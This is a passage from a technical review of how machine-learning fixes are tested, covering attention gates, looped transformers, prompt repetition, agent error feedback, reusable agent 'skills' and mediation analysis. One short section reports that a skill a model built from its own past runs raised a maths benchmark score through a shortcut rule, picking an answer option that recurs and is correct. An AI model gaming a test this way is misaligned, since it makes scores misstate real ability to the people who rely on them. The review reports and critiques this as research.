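The gate also makes training more stable, which can distort a comparison between models with and without it. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, a learning rate of 0.008 gave a perplexity of 9.20 without the gate and 7.33 with it. At a learning rate of 0.004, both versions did better, with perplexities of 7.42 and 7.29. The gate's advantage therefore fell from 1.87 to 0.13 at a learning rate that suited the ungated model.

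Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, call the original explanation of the gate "largely phenomenological". To test whether the gate does more than shrink everything equally, they compared attention outputs before and after it in a trained 1-billion-parameter model, after standardising each feature. Directions closely aligned with the sinks kept 74.0% of their variance, while weakly aligned directions kept 94.5%. When they replaced the detailed gate with one average value per token, the figures were 95.7% and 99.0%. The gate therefore acts selectively on sink-related structure, which supports the mechanism claim.

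### Long inputs

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the gate helps with long inputs. They took models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and trained them further on texts of 32,000 tokens. They then used YaRN, a method that rescales a model's encoding of positions, to extend the input limit to 128,000 tokens. They tested the models on RULER, a benchmark for long inputs.

| Input length | Ordinary model | Gated model |
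|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens, before YaRN | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| 32,000 tokens, after YaRN | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 tokens, after YaRN | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 tokens, after YaRN | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Before the extension, the two models were almost equal at 32,000 tokens, so sinks did little harm at lengths covered by training. The large difference appeared at the same length after YaRN changed the position encoding. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model relies on sinks to regulate its attention and that this pattern can't adapt to the new encoding without training. They acknowledge having no rigorous explanation of how sinks affect longer inputs.

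The experiment doesn't show that the loss of sinks caused the gain, because the full gate also reduced the average size of the largest activations from 1,053 to 94, added non-linearity and stabilised training. A gate applied earlier, to the content before a head mixes it, would help to separate these effects because it reduced the largest activations to 125 but left 29.7% of attention on the first token. If a model with this gate performed as well with YaRN as the full-gate model, the loss of sinks could not be the main reason for the gain. However, the long-input tests compared only the ordinary model and the full-gate model.

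*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) argues that a sink at the first token forces the vectors that heads compare into two opposed groups, which leaves less room to distinguish among the other tokens. This could explain weaker retrieval from long texts, but it doesn't easily explain why the two models performed equally well at 32,000 tokens before YaRN was applied. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) adds that the evidence stops at 128,000 tokens, short of the lengths that deployed models now handle.

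### Facts missing from the later layers

To complete "Barack's wife was born in", a model has to recall that Barack's wife is Michelle and then that Michelle was born in 1964. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts of this kind, about 20 for each of 2,000 entities. The training data included each fact on its own, but only 95% of the facts also appeared in two-step questions. After long training, the models answered new two-step questions about these facts almost perfectly. They still could not combine the remaining 5% after 2 million training steps.

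The explanation suggested by patching is that the layers up to the fifth look up the first fact and store the intermediate answer, "Michelle", and the later layers look up the second fact. Any fact used in the second step therefore needs another copy in the later layers, but training does not reward making that copy if the fact never appears as a second step.

Results from a comparison task support this diagnosis. When the model compared two entities, such as by age, it looked up both facts in the same early layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. It then succeeded even with facts it had never used in a comparison. The evidence is indirect because comparison is also easier in other ways; for example, each attribute has only three possible answers.

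Wang and colleagues then made layers 5 to 8 use the same weights as layers 1 to 4, so that any fact stored in the first half was also available in the second. The model began to combine the excluded facts correctly, though it learned this much more slowly than it learned to answer new questions about the other facts. The change kept the amount of computation the same and halved the number of separate layer weights, so extra capacity can't explain the improvement. But having fewer weights might itself have helped, by making it harder to memorise individual answers.

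Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested a looped transformer, which applies one block of four layers repeatedly. They compared it with two ordinary models. One applied four layers once, so it had the same number of weights but did less computation. The other had eight separate layers, so it matched the computation of two loops but had twice as many layer weights. Both ordinary models failed completely on the excluded facts, while the looped model succeeded. It needed about 7,000 epochs (passes through the training data) with two loops and 2,000 with four.

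Patching results from Kohli and colleagues complicate the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues found that the intermediate answer was ready by layer 5, even for excluded facts. In Kohli and colleagues' ordinary eight-layer model, it became readable only from layer 7, which left too few layers for the second step. A missing second fact is a different fault from a first fact retrieved too late, but reusing layers could help with either.

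Kohli and colleagues also found that success on long chains of facts could be misleading. Models trained on chains of up to 40 steps appeared to solve chains of 80, but patching showed that their answers depended mainly on the last few relations in the question. If a relation leads from many entities to the same one, long chains that end with the same relations tend to reach the same answer wherever they start. The researchers removed this shortcut by ensuring that no relation led from two different entities to the same one.

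### A second cause of the same failure

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested looped transformers more strictly in *DiscoLoop*. They invented two separate sets of 500 entities and trained a model on single facts about both sets, but on two-step questions about only the first. With two loops, the model correctly answered 71.1% of new two-step questions about the first set and 8.3% about the second. An ordinary model with equal computation and twice the layer weights scored below 20% on the first set and about 0% on the second.

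The looped model had everything that was missing according to the original diagnosis. It could recall each fact in one pass, and after the first pass it gave the correct intermediate answer a probability of almost 1 on both sets. Yet it failed on 92% of the questions about the second set, so missing facts can't be the whole explanation.

Fu and colleagues traced the remaining failures to the form of the intermediate answer. In the first pass, the shared layers receive embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. In the second pass they receive a hidden state that has only a loose resemblance to the embedding of the same entity. To test this without retraining, the researchers changed the hidden state h between the two passes, at the position of the intermediate answer, to:

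(1 − α)h + αe

Here, e is the normalised embedding of the entity that h most strongly predicted. Accuracy on the second set rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α = 0.1, and to nearly 100% with α ≈ 0.5. Unlike patching from a successful run, this correction uses only information already in the model. A further test would be to insert the embedding of a different entity, which should make the model answer as if that entity were the intermediate answer.

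Fu and colleagues then built a similar correction into the architecture and trained the model with it from the start, again with nearly perfect results on both sets. They cite a 2025 study by Ye and colleagues, which concluded that a model must see a fact in the second-step role during training before it can use it there. The results on the second set show that this isn't true of every architecture.

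Looped models trained on ordinary text divide work between passes in a related way. According to *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026), the first pass of two Ouro models answers nearly every one-step question but fails on 42% of two-step questions in the smaller model and 35% in the larger one.

### Lookahead keys

Attention heads weight earlier tokens by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one. In causal attention, a token's key can reflect only that token and the text before it. In *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that this harms understanding when later words change the meaning of earlier ones. In "the old man the boat", for example, "man" turns out to be a verb. They also point to tasks where the question comes after the text, so the model processes the text before it has the question. Repeating the prompt is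 another response to this problem.

Their method, CASTLE, keeps an ordinary key for each token and adds a lookahead key, which changes as the model reads on:

new lookahead key = old lookahead key + g × content of the newest token

The factor g lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how well the two tokens match. The model still has no access to text it has not yet read or generated. It combines the two keys' scores as follows:

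attention score = ordinary score − SiLU(lookahead score), where SiLU(z) = z · σ(z)

The extra keys need more weight matrices, so Song and colleagues cut the number of attention heads from 16 to 9 in most models to keep the parameter counts about equal. After training on 50 billion tokens, CASTLE had a lower validation loss (prediction error on new text) at every size. The improvement was 0.006 at 160 million parameters, 0.025 at 353 million, 0.036 at 756 million and 0.035 at 1.3 billion.

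With two keys per head, CASTLE still had 18 keys, compared with 16 in the ordinary models. The researchers therefore ran a shorter experiment at the largest size in which they cut CASTLE to 8 heads and 16 keys, which also left it with fewer parameters. The loss was 2.511, compared with 2.503 for the full version and 2.543 for the ordinary model, so most of the gain did not come from extra keys.

None of the reported tests isolates the tasks covered by the diagnosis. Song and colleagues used eight general benchmarks, on which CASTLE raised the largest model's average from 50.3% to 50.7% without worked examples and from 50.0% to 51.8% with five. They did not test sentences like "the old man the boat" or compare questions placed before a text with the same questions placed after it. If the diagnosis is correct, CASTLE should help more when the question comes after the text.

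When each key could take in only the next 128 tokens, the largest model kept about three quarters of the gain it had with a limit of 512. Under the 128-token limit, a question can't affect the key of a word more than 128 tokens before it, so distant questions probably account for little of the improvement in loss.

The formula also suggests that CASTLE may help mainly by letting the model ignore earlier tokens that have become irrelevant, rather than by reinterpreting them. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so a lookahead key can raise an attention score by at most about 0.28 but can lower it without limit. A lookahead score of 5 reduces a token's weight more than a hundredfold relative to an unaffected token. The content that heads copy from "man" does not change after the model first reads the word, and Song and colleagues leave updating that content to future work.

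### Matching capacity and computation

Matching two architectures on one quantity often makes them differ on another. Looping a block adds computation without adding weights, while stacking new layers adds both, so Kohli and colleagues needed two baselines. Song and colleagues matched the number of parameters, but lookahead keys require additional computation. They prove that training computation grows with text length at the same rate as in ordinary attention, but the total amounts can still differ.

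Even a comparison with a model matched on both quantities may not isolate the diagnosed cause. Isolating it requires a variant that adds or removes the same capacity but leaves the cause in place. If the diagnosis is right, this variant should show little of the gain.

| Change | Useful variant |
|---|---|
| Full attention gate | The gate shared by all heads, which leaves a large sink, tested on long inputs |
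| Layers 5–8 share weights with layers 1–4 | Neighbouring layers share weights (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on), so the later half still can't use facts stored in the earlier half |
| Lookahead keys | The same extra matrices and subtraction, but with the second key built from earlier tokens instead of later ones |

Results can also vary by chance, because training starts from random weights. Kohli and colleagues trained one looped model five times on long chains, changing only the random seed. Running extra loops after training gave no benefit in one run and helped in another without any drawback. In the other three, extra loops helped to varying degrees, but accuracy fell when they continued for too long. Starting certain weight matrices at zero made the pattern more consistent. A researcher who trained each architecture only once could therefore have mistaken an effect of the starting weights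 for an effect of the number of loops.

The same caution applies to CASTLE's gain of 0.006 in the smallest model. In the shorter experiments at that size, varying only the lookahead limit changed the loss by about as much, and the loss didn't steadily rise or fall as the limit increased.

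## Prompts, feedback and agent software

Changing the prompt replaces an input x that a model fails on with another input x′, but doesn't change the function f that the model computes. This helps only if f(x′) is already correct. A prompt can supply missing information or avoid triggering a fault, but it can't remove the fault.

In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to help a model that lacked information. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, 300 short factual questions, and it answered 5.0% correctly. They then told it to answer only from facts it could recall, and otherwise to admit that it didn't know and propose a search query. This instruction reduced wrong answers from 263 to 45, but it also lowered accuracy to 2.0%. Accuracy rose to 60.0% when the researchers answered each search request with relevant passages, and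 to 72.0% when they supplied passages with every question. The passages came from pages that the benchmark itself cites as sources, so an ordinary web search would probably help less.

Some faults hardly respond to instructions. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a model that repeated some short sequence of text in 46% of its answers and fell into loops or repeated whole sentences in 4–6%. Instructions in the system prompt had no effect on the repetition. Training on 200 clean examples reduced repetition on one long Chinese task from 20% to 0%, but the model still repeated itself elsewhere.

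### Giving the prompt twice

Causal attention prevents the early words of a prompt from drawing on later ones. When a question follows its answer options, for example, the options can't draw on the question. Lookahead keys address this limit in the architecture. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) changed only the input, giving the model the whole prompt twice. Each token in the second copy can draw on all of the first copy, including words that come later in the prompt.

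They tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on seven benchmarks in early 2025. They ran three of the benchmarks twice, once with the options before the question and once with the options after it, which made 70 combinations of model and test. They counted a win or a loss when results with and without repetition differed at the 10% significance level on McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that exactly one method answers correctly. Without step-by-step reasoning, repetition had 47 wins and no losses. If repetition made no difference, only about seven of the 70 results would be significant, split between wins and losses.

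Leviathan and colleagues designed two of the seven benchmarks to show the method's benefits. One asks for the 25th name in a list of 50, and repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on it from 21.33% to 97.33%. But repetition also won at least 33 of the 56 tests on established benchmarks, since the two designed benchmarks account for at most 14 of its wins.

To control for length, the researchers padded the prompt with full stops until it was as long as the repeated version. This did not improve results, so a longer input alone is not enough. If the diagnosis is right, repetition should also help more when the options come before the question, and it did.

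The padding control doesn't rule out other explanations, because full stops have no content. A second copy also puts the prompt's content closer to the answer and gives attention heads a second place to find it. A stricter control would stop the second copy from attending to the first, which would remove its supposed advantage but preserve its length, content and position.

When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt produced 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues had expected little effect because models often begin their reasoning by restating the prompt themselves. They didn't test this explanation. Reasoning may also have corrected many of the same errors in other ways, leaving fewer for repetition to fix. If repetition helped again when models reasoned without restating the question, that would favour the researchers' explanation.

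Adding further copies helps on some tasks but not others. A token in the kth copy can draw on k − 1 complete copies and on its own copy up to that point. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) reports that each added copy improved results on tasks that label individual tokens, whereas earlier studies found no such benefit on tasks about whole sequences. A third copy also often helped substantially on Leviathan and colleagues' two list tasks, which require the model to find one particular item. Both results fit the idea that repetition improves the model's representation of individual tokens.

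### Repeating only selected tokens

Repeating a long prompt takes a lot of compute. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, accept the diagnosis but append only about 15% of its tokens, introduced by the phrase "Pay attention to these key tokens". They choose tokens that are hard to predict from the preceding text, because the surrounding words already convey much of what a predictable token would add. For a question about farmers who hunt hawks, the appended words include "Wyoming", "chickens", "hunted" and "mice".

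The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Input | Average of seven benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt once | 66.9% | 62.5% |
| Prompt twice | 68.5% | 60.3% |
| Prompt once, plus selected tokens | 68.3% | 63.2% |
| Prompt twice, first copy deleted after processing | 64.4% | 60.3% |

Repeating only the selected tokens gave most of the average gain from full repetition. On one benchmark, Widjaja and colleagues also tried random tokens and highly predictable ones, and both helped much less, so the choice of tokens matters. But a list of keywords might work as a reminder even in a model where every token could already attend to every other.

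The wording of the introductory phrase also mattered. The same tokens helped less when they followed the prompt without an introduction or appeared inside markup. The diagnosis doesn't predict this, since the appended tokens can attend to the whole prompt in every case. Accuracy also didn't rise steadily as the researchers repeated more tokens.

The last row of the table looks like stronger evidence against the diagnosis, but the test is confounded. If the diagnosis is right, the hidden states of the second copy should contain the context that the first copy's lack, so keeping only the second copy should work at least as well as a single prompt. It worked worse on average. But deleting the first copy also deletes the first token of the input, which often serves as the attention sink that models need to produce fluent text. A fairer test would keep that token and delete the rest of the first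 copy.

Full repetition also reduced MMLU accuracy in two of the three models tested, including Gemma 4, where accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.9%. The follow-up therefore supports repetition as a useful technique, though a less reliable one than the 47 wins suggest. It adds little support for the diagnosis about early and late tokens.

### Showing an agent its failed call

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, often by writing calls to software tools. Software called a harness runs each call and adds the call and its result to the transcript that the model reads before the next step. If a call fails, the transcript contains both the call and an error message, which should help the model avoid repeating the mistake.

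Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether this works in six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Most tests used a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. Each test had a correct call and a failed version of it with a small change, such as a missing argument.

Gumaan compared the probability that the model would write the failed call after three different transcripts. The first contained no attempt, the second contained the failed call and a neutral acknowledgement, and the third contained the failed call and its error message. This separates two effects:

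copying effect = log P(failed call, after the call and a neutral reply) − log P(failed call, after no attempt)

message effect = log P(failed call, after the call and its error message) − log P(failed call, after the call and a neutral reply)

The two effects add up to the total change. If a model learned from the error message to avoid a call, the message effect would be negative. The table gives the changes in natural-log units, where adding 1 multiplies a probability by about 2.7.

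| Change in log-probability | SmolLM2-135M | SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed call: copying effect | +21.69 | +11.67 |
| Failed call: message effect | +2.23 | +2.24 |
| Failed call: total | +23.92 | +13.91 |
| Correct call: total | +11.34 | +2.30 |

In five of the six models, the correct call became more likely because it shares most of its tokens with the failed one, but the likelihood of the failed call increased much more. In the sixth, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correct call became slightly less likely. In a second set of tests, where the models repaired short programs, real error messages made the faulty program slightly less likely, but copying had an opposite effect many times larger.

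The controls support the copying explanation. The log-probability of the tested call was 13.7 units lower when the transcript contained a different failed call than when it contained the tested call itself. Lengthening the neutral reply to match the error message didn't reduce the copying effect.

If copying causes the model to repeat a failed call, hiding the call should work better than telling the model not to repeat it. Replacing the call with a short description of the error lowered the call's log-probability by 13.2 units, and replacing it with just a note that the attempt had failed worked equally well. An instruction not to repeat failed calls changed the log-probability by +0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

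### From probabilities to completed tasks

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks.

| Treatment of failed calls | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Call and error shown | 42% | 31% |
| Same, plus an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% |
| Description shown instead of the call | 33% | 16% |
| Call and error shown, exact repeats blocked | 42% | 8% |
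| Failed step deleted | 33% | 80% |

The description and the block reduced repetition, but neither led to more completed tasks. In one run with the block, the model repeated the same faulty call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. The block counted this as a new call, but the fault remained. The instruction helped the model solve four more tasks without clearly reducing repetition, so its benefit probably had another cause.

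The last row complicates the claim that feedback backfires. When the mistakes were its own, the agent repeated them far more often with no record of them than with the standard record, even though that record made copying more likely. Without a record, the transcript stayed the same, so the agent, which always chose the most probable next token, made the same call again. In the earlier tests, Gumaan supplied failed calls that none of the models would have written as their first choice, so feedback could easily make those calls more likely but could do little to make them less likely. The description may work better than the standard record, but the margin of error for its advantage just includes zero.

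Copying was weaker in the larger models of SmolLM2, the only model family in the study with more than one size. Gumaan tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters and warns against extrapolating to larger ones.

### The same instruction at four levels of software

Jin and colleagues tested four larger models on the same 1,872 tasks from nine benchmarks, changing one factor at a time: the model, the written instructions, the surrounding software, or the budget of tokens, turns and time. They report 718,848 agent runs, although the full design in their appendix adds up to 898,560.

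The written instructions, called skills, are reusable texts added to the prompt that explain how to do a kind of task. Qwen3.5-9B wrote some in a single attempt and developed others from its scores or past runs. When a skill developed from past runs failed to beat the short human-written one it started from, the researchers usually kept the human version.

The software had four levels, each of which adds something to the one before:

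- Minimal: the benchmark's own prompt, plus the skill if there is one.
- Interface: a standard format for answers or tool calls.
- Execution: error messages, with up to three retries.
- Reflection: one chance to revise the work, with no information about whether it was correct.

Jin and colleagues tested an 18-word, human-written skill that instructs the model to use the supplied text and return the shortest passage that answers the question. They used 300 questions from SQuAD, a reading test that requires an exact match with a reference answer. When asked which company won a free advertisement during Super Bowl 50, Qwen3.5-9B without the skill answered in a full sentence, which counted as wrong. With the skill, it answered "Death Wish Coffee".

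| Software level | Exact match without skill | Exact match with skill | Gain in points | Reply contains the answer, without → with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 10.7% | 76.9% | +66.2 | 96.1% → 96.6% |
| Interface | 36.6% | 55.0% | +18.4 | 95.7% → 96.3% |
| Execution | 78.6% | 80.8% | +2.2 | 95.0% → 95.3% |
| Reflection | 79.3% | 79.2% | −0.1 | 95.3% → 94.7% |

The 18-word skill fixed the format of the model's answers, but a test at only the minimal level could make this look like a large improvement in reading comprehension. For the last column, Jin and colleagues rescored the saved replies and accepted any reply of up to 100 words that contained a correct answer. By this measure, the model succeeded 96.1% of the time without the skill, and the skill added half a percentage point. The skill's original gain also almost disappeared once the software enforced the answer format.

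Rescoring by content gives slightly too much credit. In a hand check of SQuAD replies that failed exact match but passed a similar test, about 92–97% deserved credit.

The interface level also reduced the score with the skill from 76.9% to 55.0%. The replies still contained the right answers, but many lacked the tags the interface required. At the execution level, the software had to request a valid answer in about a third of the runs with this skill.

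Other skills addressed failures that the software could not. On a benchmark of multi-step procedures, Qwen3.5-9B made a payment without meeting a required condition. This caused no error, so the execution level reported nothing. A skill that added the missing check raised the score by 13 to 15 points at each of the first three levels, but by only 3.6 points with reflection.

### Matching the fix to the failure

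These cases suggest that the type of failure determines which fix will help. To test this, Jin and colleagues labelled failed runs by their earliest decisive error and chose a matching fix for each type of error before looking at the results. They then compared how often each fix turned a failure by Qwen3.5-9B into a success.

| Failure type | Cases | Matched fix | Skill | Execution-level software | Larger budget | Stronger model |
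|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 53 | Skill | 20.8% | 9.4% | 3.8% | 37.7% |
| Execution or answer format | 428 | Software | 18.4% | 33.5% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Missing knowledge | 267 | Stronger model | 1.5% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 65.5% |

For execution and format errors, the matched fix beat the average of the other three by 9.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 13.9. Rerunning the same agent recovered only 4.3%, so chance recovery explains little of this. The stronger model recovered more, but using it replaces the failing model rather than repairing it.

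For procedural errors, the matched fix, skills, had an advantage of 3.8 points, with an interval from −5.7 to +14.5. This leaves open whether skills are the right fix for these errors. Skills did better than the other two fixes that kept the same model, but there were only 53 cases, all from one benchmark. The cases of missing knowledge also came from a single benchmark.

The execution level combines error messages with extra attempts, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the two. Giving the agent the same number of retries without the messages would separate them. The labels are another weakness. Only 56.5% of the failures in the wider analysis received one, and when one of the researchers checked 20 of the spreadsheet labels, only 7 matched the cause the researcher identified. But across the less certain groups of labels, 81% of the cases with a determinable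 cause pointed to the same kind of fix.

### When the software can detect an error

Execution-level software can react only to errors it detects. Jin and colleagues divided the interface-level failures of Qwen3.5-9B into those with a visible error signal, such as a failed tool call or a missing answer tag, and those without one. The table shows how many in each group became successes at the execution level.

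| Benchmark | With a signal | Without a signal |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 76.9% | 1.3% |
| Multi-step questions, text supplied | 63.5% | 1.8% |
| Multi-step questions, search required | 24.2% | 1.5% |
| Spreadsheets | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| Multi-step procedures | 4.0% | 10.6% |

The design largely explains the contrast in the first two rows. On those benchmarks, the software prompts the model again only when a reply lacks a valid answer field, so it never retries a wrong answer in the right format. On SQuAD, 98.7% of the recoveries were format corrections.

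An error signal is often not enough for a model to complete a task correctly. On spreadsheet tasks, the model corrected about two thirds of the errors it responded to, but only about a fifth of those runs ended with a correct workbook. On programming tasks, it encountered an error in 70–76% of runs and repaired at most 2% of them. Jin and colleagues attribute the low repair rate to test reports not detailed enough to locate the fault.

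It was also hard to use the failure type to choose a fix in advance. A program that predicted the failure type from the task text and then chose a fix scored 40.1%, less than the 45.3% from using the same combination of skill and software for every task. Running a small trial first worked better. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5.6-sol, a stronger model, on 20 labelled tasks from each benchmark, and switched the whole benchmark to GPT-5.6-sol only if it did better on those tasks. This scored 57.4 and cost 36% less than always using GPT-5.6-sol, which scored 53.5.

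### Skills that fail elsewhere

The need for a signal helps to explain a more severe failure. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-sol a skill that Qwen3.5-9B had optimised for answering multi-step questions from supplied text. Accuracy scored on the answer field fell from 62.0% to 13.6%, because the skill led the model to fill that field with a worksheet of extracted facts. When scored by content, its replies still contained a correct answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 76.8% without the skill.

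More advanced software did not improve accuracy, which was 12.2% at both the execution and the reflection level. The worksheet was a valid entry in the answer field, so it caused no error message, and the reflection step did not correct it.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the skill was overfitted to the model that built it, but their other results fit this conclusion poorly. At the interface level, the skill also reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 59.3% to 44.0% and the share of its replies containing a correct answer from 66.1% to 51.6%. Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 changed by only +2.0 and −0.4 points. A simpler explanation would be that the skill is poor and harms some models more than others.

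A different skill succeeded on its own benchmark by using a shortcut. In a multiple-choice mathematics test, one answer option recurs and is correct whenever it appears. The skill that Qwen3.5-9B developed from its past runs included a rule to choose this option. Overall accuracy rose from about 35% to 56%. On the 53 questions with the recurring option, it rose from 11.2% to 71.5%, but on the other 71 it fell from 52.7% to 43.7%. The researchers did not test the skill with that rule removed, so they can't say how much of either change the rule caused.

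## Whether the gain comes from the diagnosed mechanism

A fix often changes several things at once, as the skill with the multiple-choice rule did. Scores from before and after the fix can't show which change helped. Mediation analysis adds a third measurement, the score of the fixed model with the diagnosed mechanism restored to its old state.

### Splitting a gain

Let Y(t, m) be the model's score, where t is 1 with the intervention and 0 without it, and m is the state of the mechanism. The mechanism is in state M₀ in the original model and in state M₁ after the intervention. The total gain is Y(1, M₁) − Y(0, M₀), which is equal to:

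[Y(1, M₁) − Y(1, M₀)] + [Y(1, M₀) − Y(0, M₀)]

The gain can be split into the part that comes from changing the mechanism and the part that comes from something else. Suppose a fix raises accuracy from 60% to 72%, but accuracy is still 70% when researchers apply the fix and hold the mechanism in its old state. Then 72 − 70 = 2 points come from changing the mechanism, and the other 70 − 60 = 10 points do not.

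The cow classifiers give more extreme results. If the background's old contribution were restored, the blur team's classifier would still score 100% on the beach test, so none of its gain comes from a change in that contribution. The background team's classifier would fall back to 0%, which means the change accounts for all of its gain.

Some studies use a different formula. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) measures how much of a language model's gender bias passes through particular neurons and attention heads by putting the changed mechanism into the otherwise unchanged model. In the notation used here, that gives Y(0, M₁) − Y(0, M₀). Suppose Y(0, M₁) is 65%. The mechanism then adds 5 points on its own but only 2 on top of the other changes, perhaps because it corrects some of the same errors as they do. Adding these 5 points to the 10 from the other changes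 gives 15, more than the actual gain of 12. Parts calculated this way are guaranteed to add up to the total only in linear models, as noted in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022). Studies should therefore state which formula they used, and preferably report both results.

### What the formula assumes

Researchers can hold the mechanism in its old state to measure how much of the gain comes from it, but only if doing so changes nothing else and the part they hold contains the whole mechanism. If a backup component does the same job, researchers will wrongly count the gain from the backup as coming from outside the mechanism.

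The mixed model must also work normally, but a retrained network may be unable to use activations from its earlier version. If the mixed model's accuracy falls to 50% for that reason, the mechanism's contribution under the formula comes out at 22 points, even though the total gain was only 12.

Researchers who only measure the mechanism, without setting it, must also assume that nothing else influences both the mechanism and the score. Longer training, for example, might change the mechanism and separately raise accuracy. Setting the mechanism directly, as in activation patching, avoids this problem.

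Holding a mechanism fixed after retraining is often impractical. Researchers can then use a control intervention to estimate how much of the gain comes from side effects, as the steering experiments did with random heads and random concepts. This works if the control has the same side effects as the real intervention but doesn't change the mechanism.

### Training a model to look at the wrong regions

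In visual question answering, models answer questions about a picture, but they often guess from the question alone. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" when asked a banana's color without using the picture. The benchmark VQA-CPv2 exposes this guessing because the common answers to each type of question differ between its training and test sets.

One diagnosis was that models fail to use the relevant part of the picture. Two training methods, HINT and SCR, are meant to correct this. Both measure how strongly each region influences the model's answer. HINT penalises the model when its ranking of the regions differs from a ranking based on where people looked. SCR penalises it when an unimportant region influences the right answer more than an important one, or when the region that contributes most to the right answer contributes even more to wrong answers.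 Both methods raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by 8 to 10 points.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the regions mattered. They repeated the training with reversed importance scores, which directed the model to irrelevant regions. They also tried random scores, either fixed or redrawn on every pass through the data. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

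| Regions favoured in training | HINT, test | HINT, training | SCR, test | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% | 84.0% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 73.9% | 49.1% | 75.9% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 71.2% | 49.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 72.0% | 49.1% | 70.0% |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1% | 71.9% | 49.2% | 69.6% |

HINT gained 8.1 points with relevant regions and 7.9 with irrelevant ones, so the choice of regions accounts for 0.2 points of the gain. For SCR, the corresponding difference is −0.1 points.

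The fall in training accuracy suggests another explanation. Shrestha and colleagues argue that any of these penalties disrupts what the model has learned about common answers. This disruption helps on VQA-CPv2, where that knowledge is misleading, but should hurt where it is useful. On VQAv2, a benchmark with similar answers in training and testing, accuracy did fall, from 64.4% to 61.3% with both methods.

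To test this explanation, they replaced the region penalties with one that uses no regions at all:

total loss = ordinary loss + loss for failing to give every answer a score of zero

The added term penalises the model for confidence in any answer, right or wrong. When applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, it raised test accuracy to 48.9%, while training accuracy fell to 78.0%.

The human guidance did have some effect on the mechanism. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region that most influenced it was among the three most relevant ones. This was true of 29.8% of correct answers with HINT and 19.8% with SCR, both higher than in the control versions. Guidance also seems to have changed which questions the model got right. The guided HINT model and its controls were both right or both wrong on 90–92% of questions, while the controls matched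 one another on 94–97%.

The results for HINT and SCR support the claim that behaviour improved and a weak version of the claim that the mechanism changed, but not the claim that the change in mechanism caused the improvement. The diagnosis may still be correct, because we can't tell how well a properly grounded model would do from one that gets 70% of its correct answers without proper grounding.

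### A test that requires the picture

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, argue that VQA-CPv2 and similar benchmarks are poor tests of this diagnosis because models can pass them without using the relevant image regions. On VQA-CPv2, the type of model that Shrestha and colleagues used answered 36% of the questions correctly without relying on those regions, and only 14% while relying on them. Better grounding could easily leave accuracy unchanged on such a test.

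One test keeps the question the same but changes the object it asks about, so the right answer might change from "cat" to "dog" or "bird". With this change, correct answers without proper grounding became rare, at 4–6% of questions. Four trained models scored only 14–21% on the test.

Reich and Schultz then retrained these models on inputs that always contained accurate information about the relevant objects. Accuracy rose to 59–64%, and the models relied on the relevant regions for 57–66% of questions, up from 19–27%. Accuracy on the unaltered questions rose by less than 2 points, so general improvement doesn't explain the result.

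This is better evidence that grounding matters, but it has no control to show whether better grounding caused the gain. Cleaner training inputs could have improved both the models' grounding and their ability to work out an answer. Adding equally accurate information about irrelevant objects would help separate the two. The inputs were also coded lists of object names, attributes and locations instead of real pictures, and the relevant object may be much easier to find in a list.

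Reich and Schultz also cite an earlier study which found that grounding strongly predicted correct answers on both ordinary and shifted tests. According to the same study, the conclusion can change greatly depending on how grounding is measured.

### Subtracting the effect of a distorted picture

Models that describe pictures sometimes mention objects that aren't there, an error called object hallucination. A common diagnosis is that the model relies too much on which words and objects usually occur together and too little on the picture.

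Contrastive decoding tries to remove this influence without retraining. The model processes the input twice, once normally and once in a distorted form meant to encourage hallucination. If a possible next token scores z on the normal input and z* on the distorted one, its new score is:

new score = (1 + α)z − αz*

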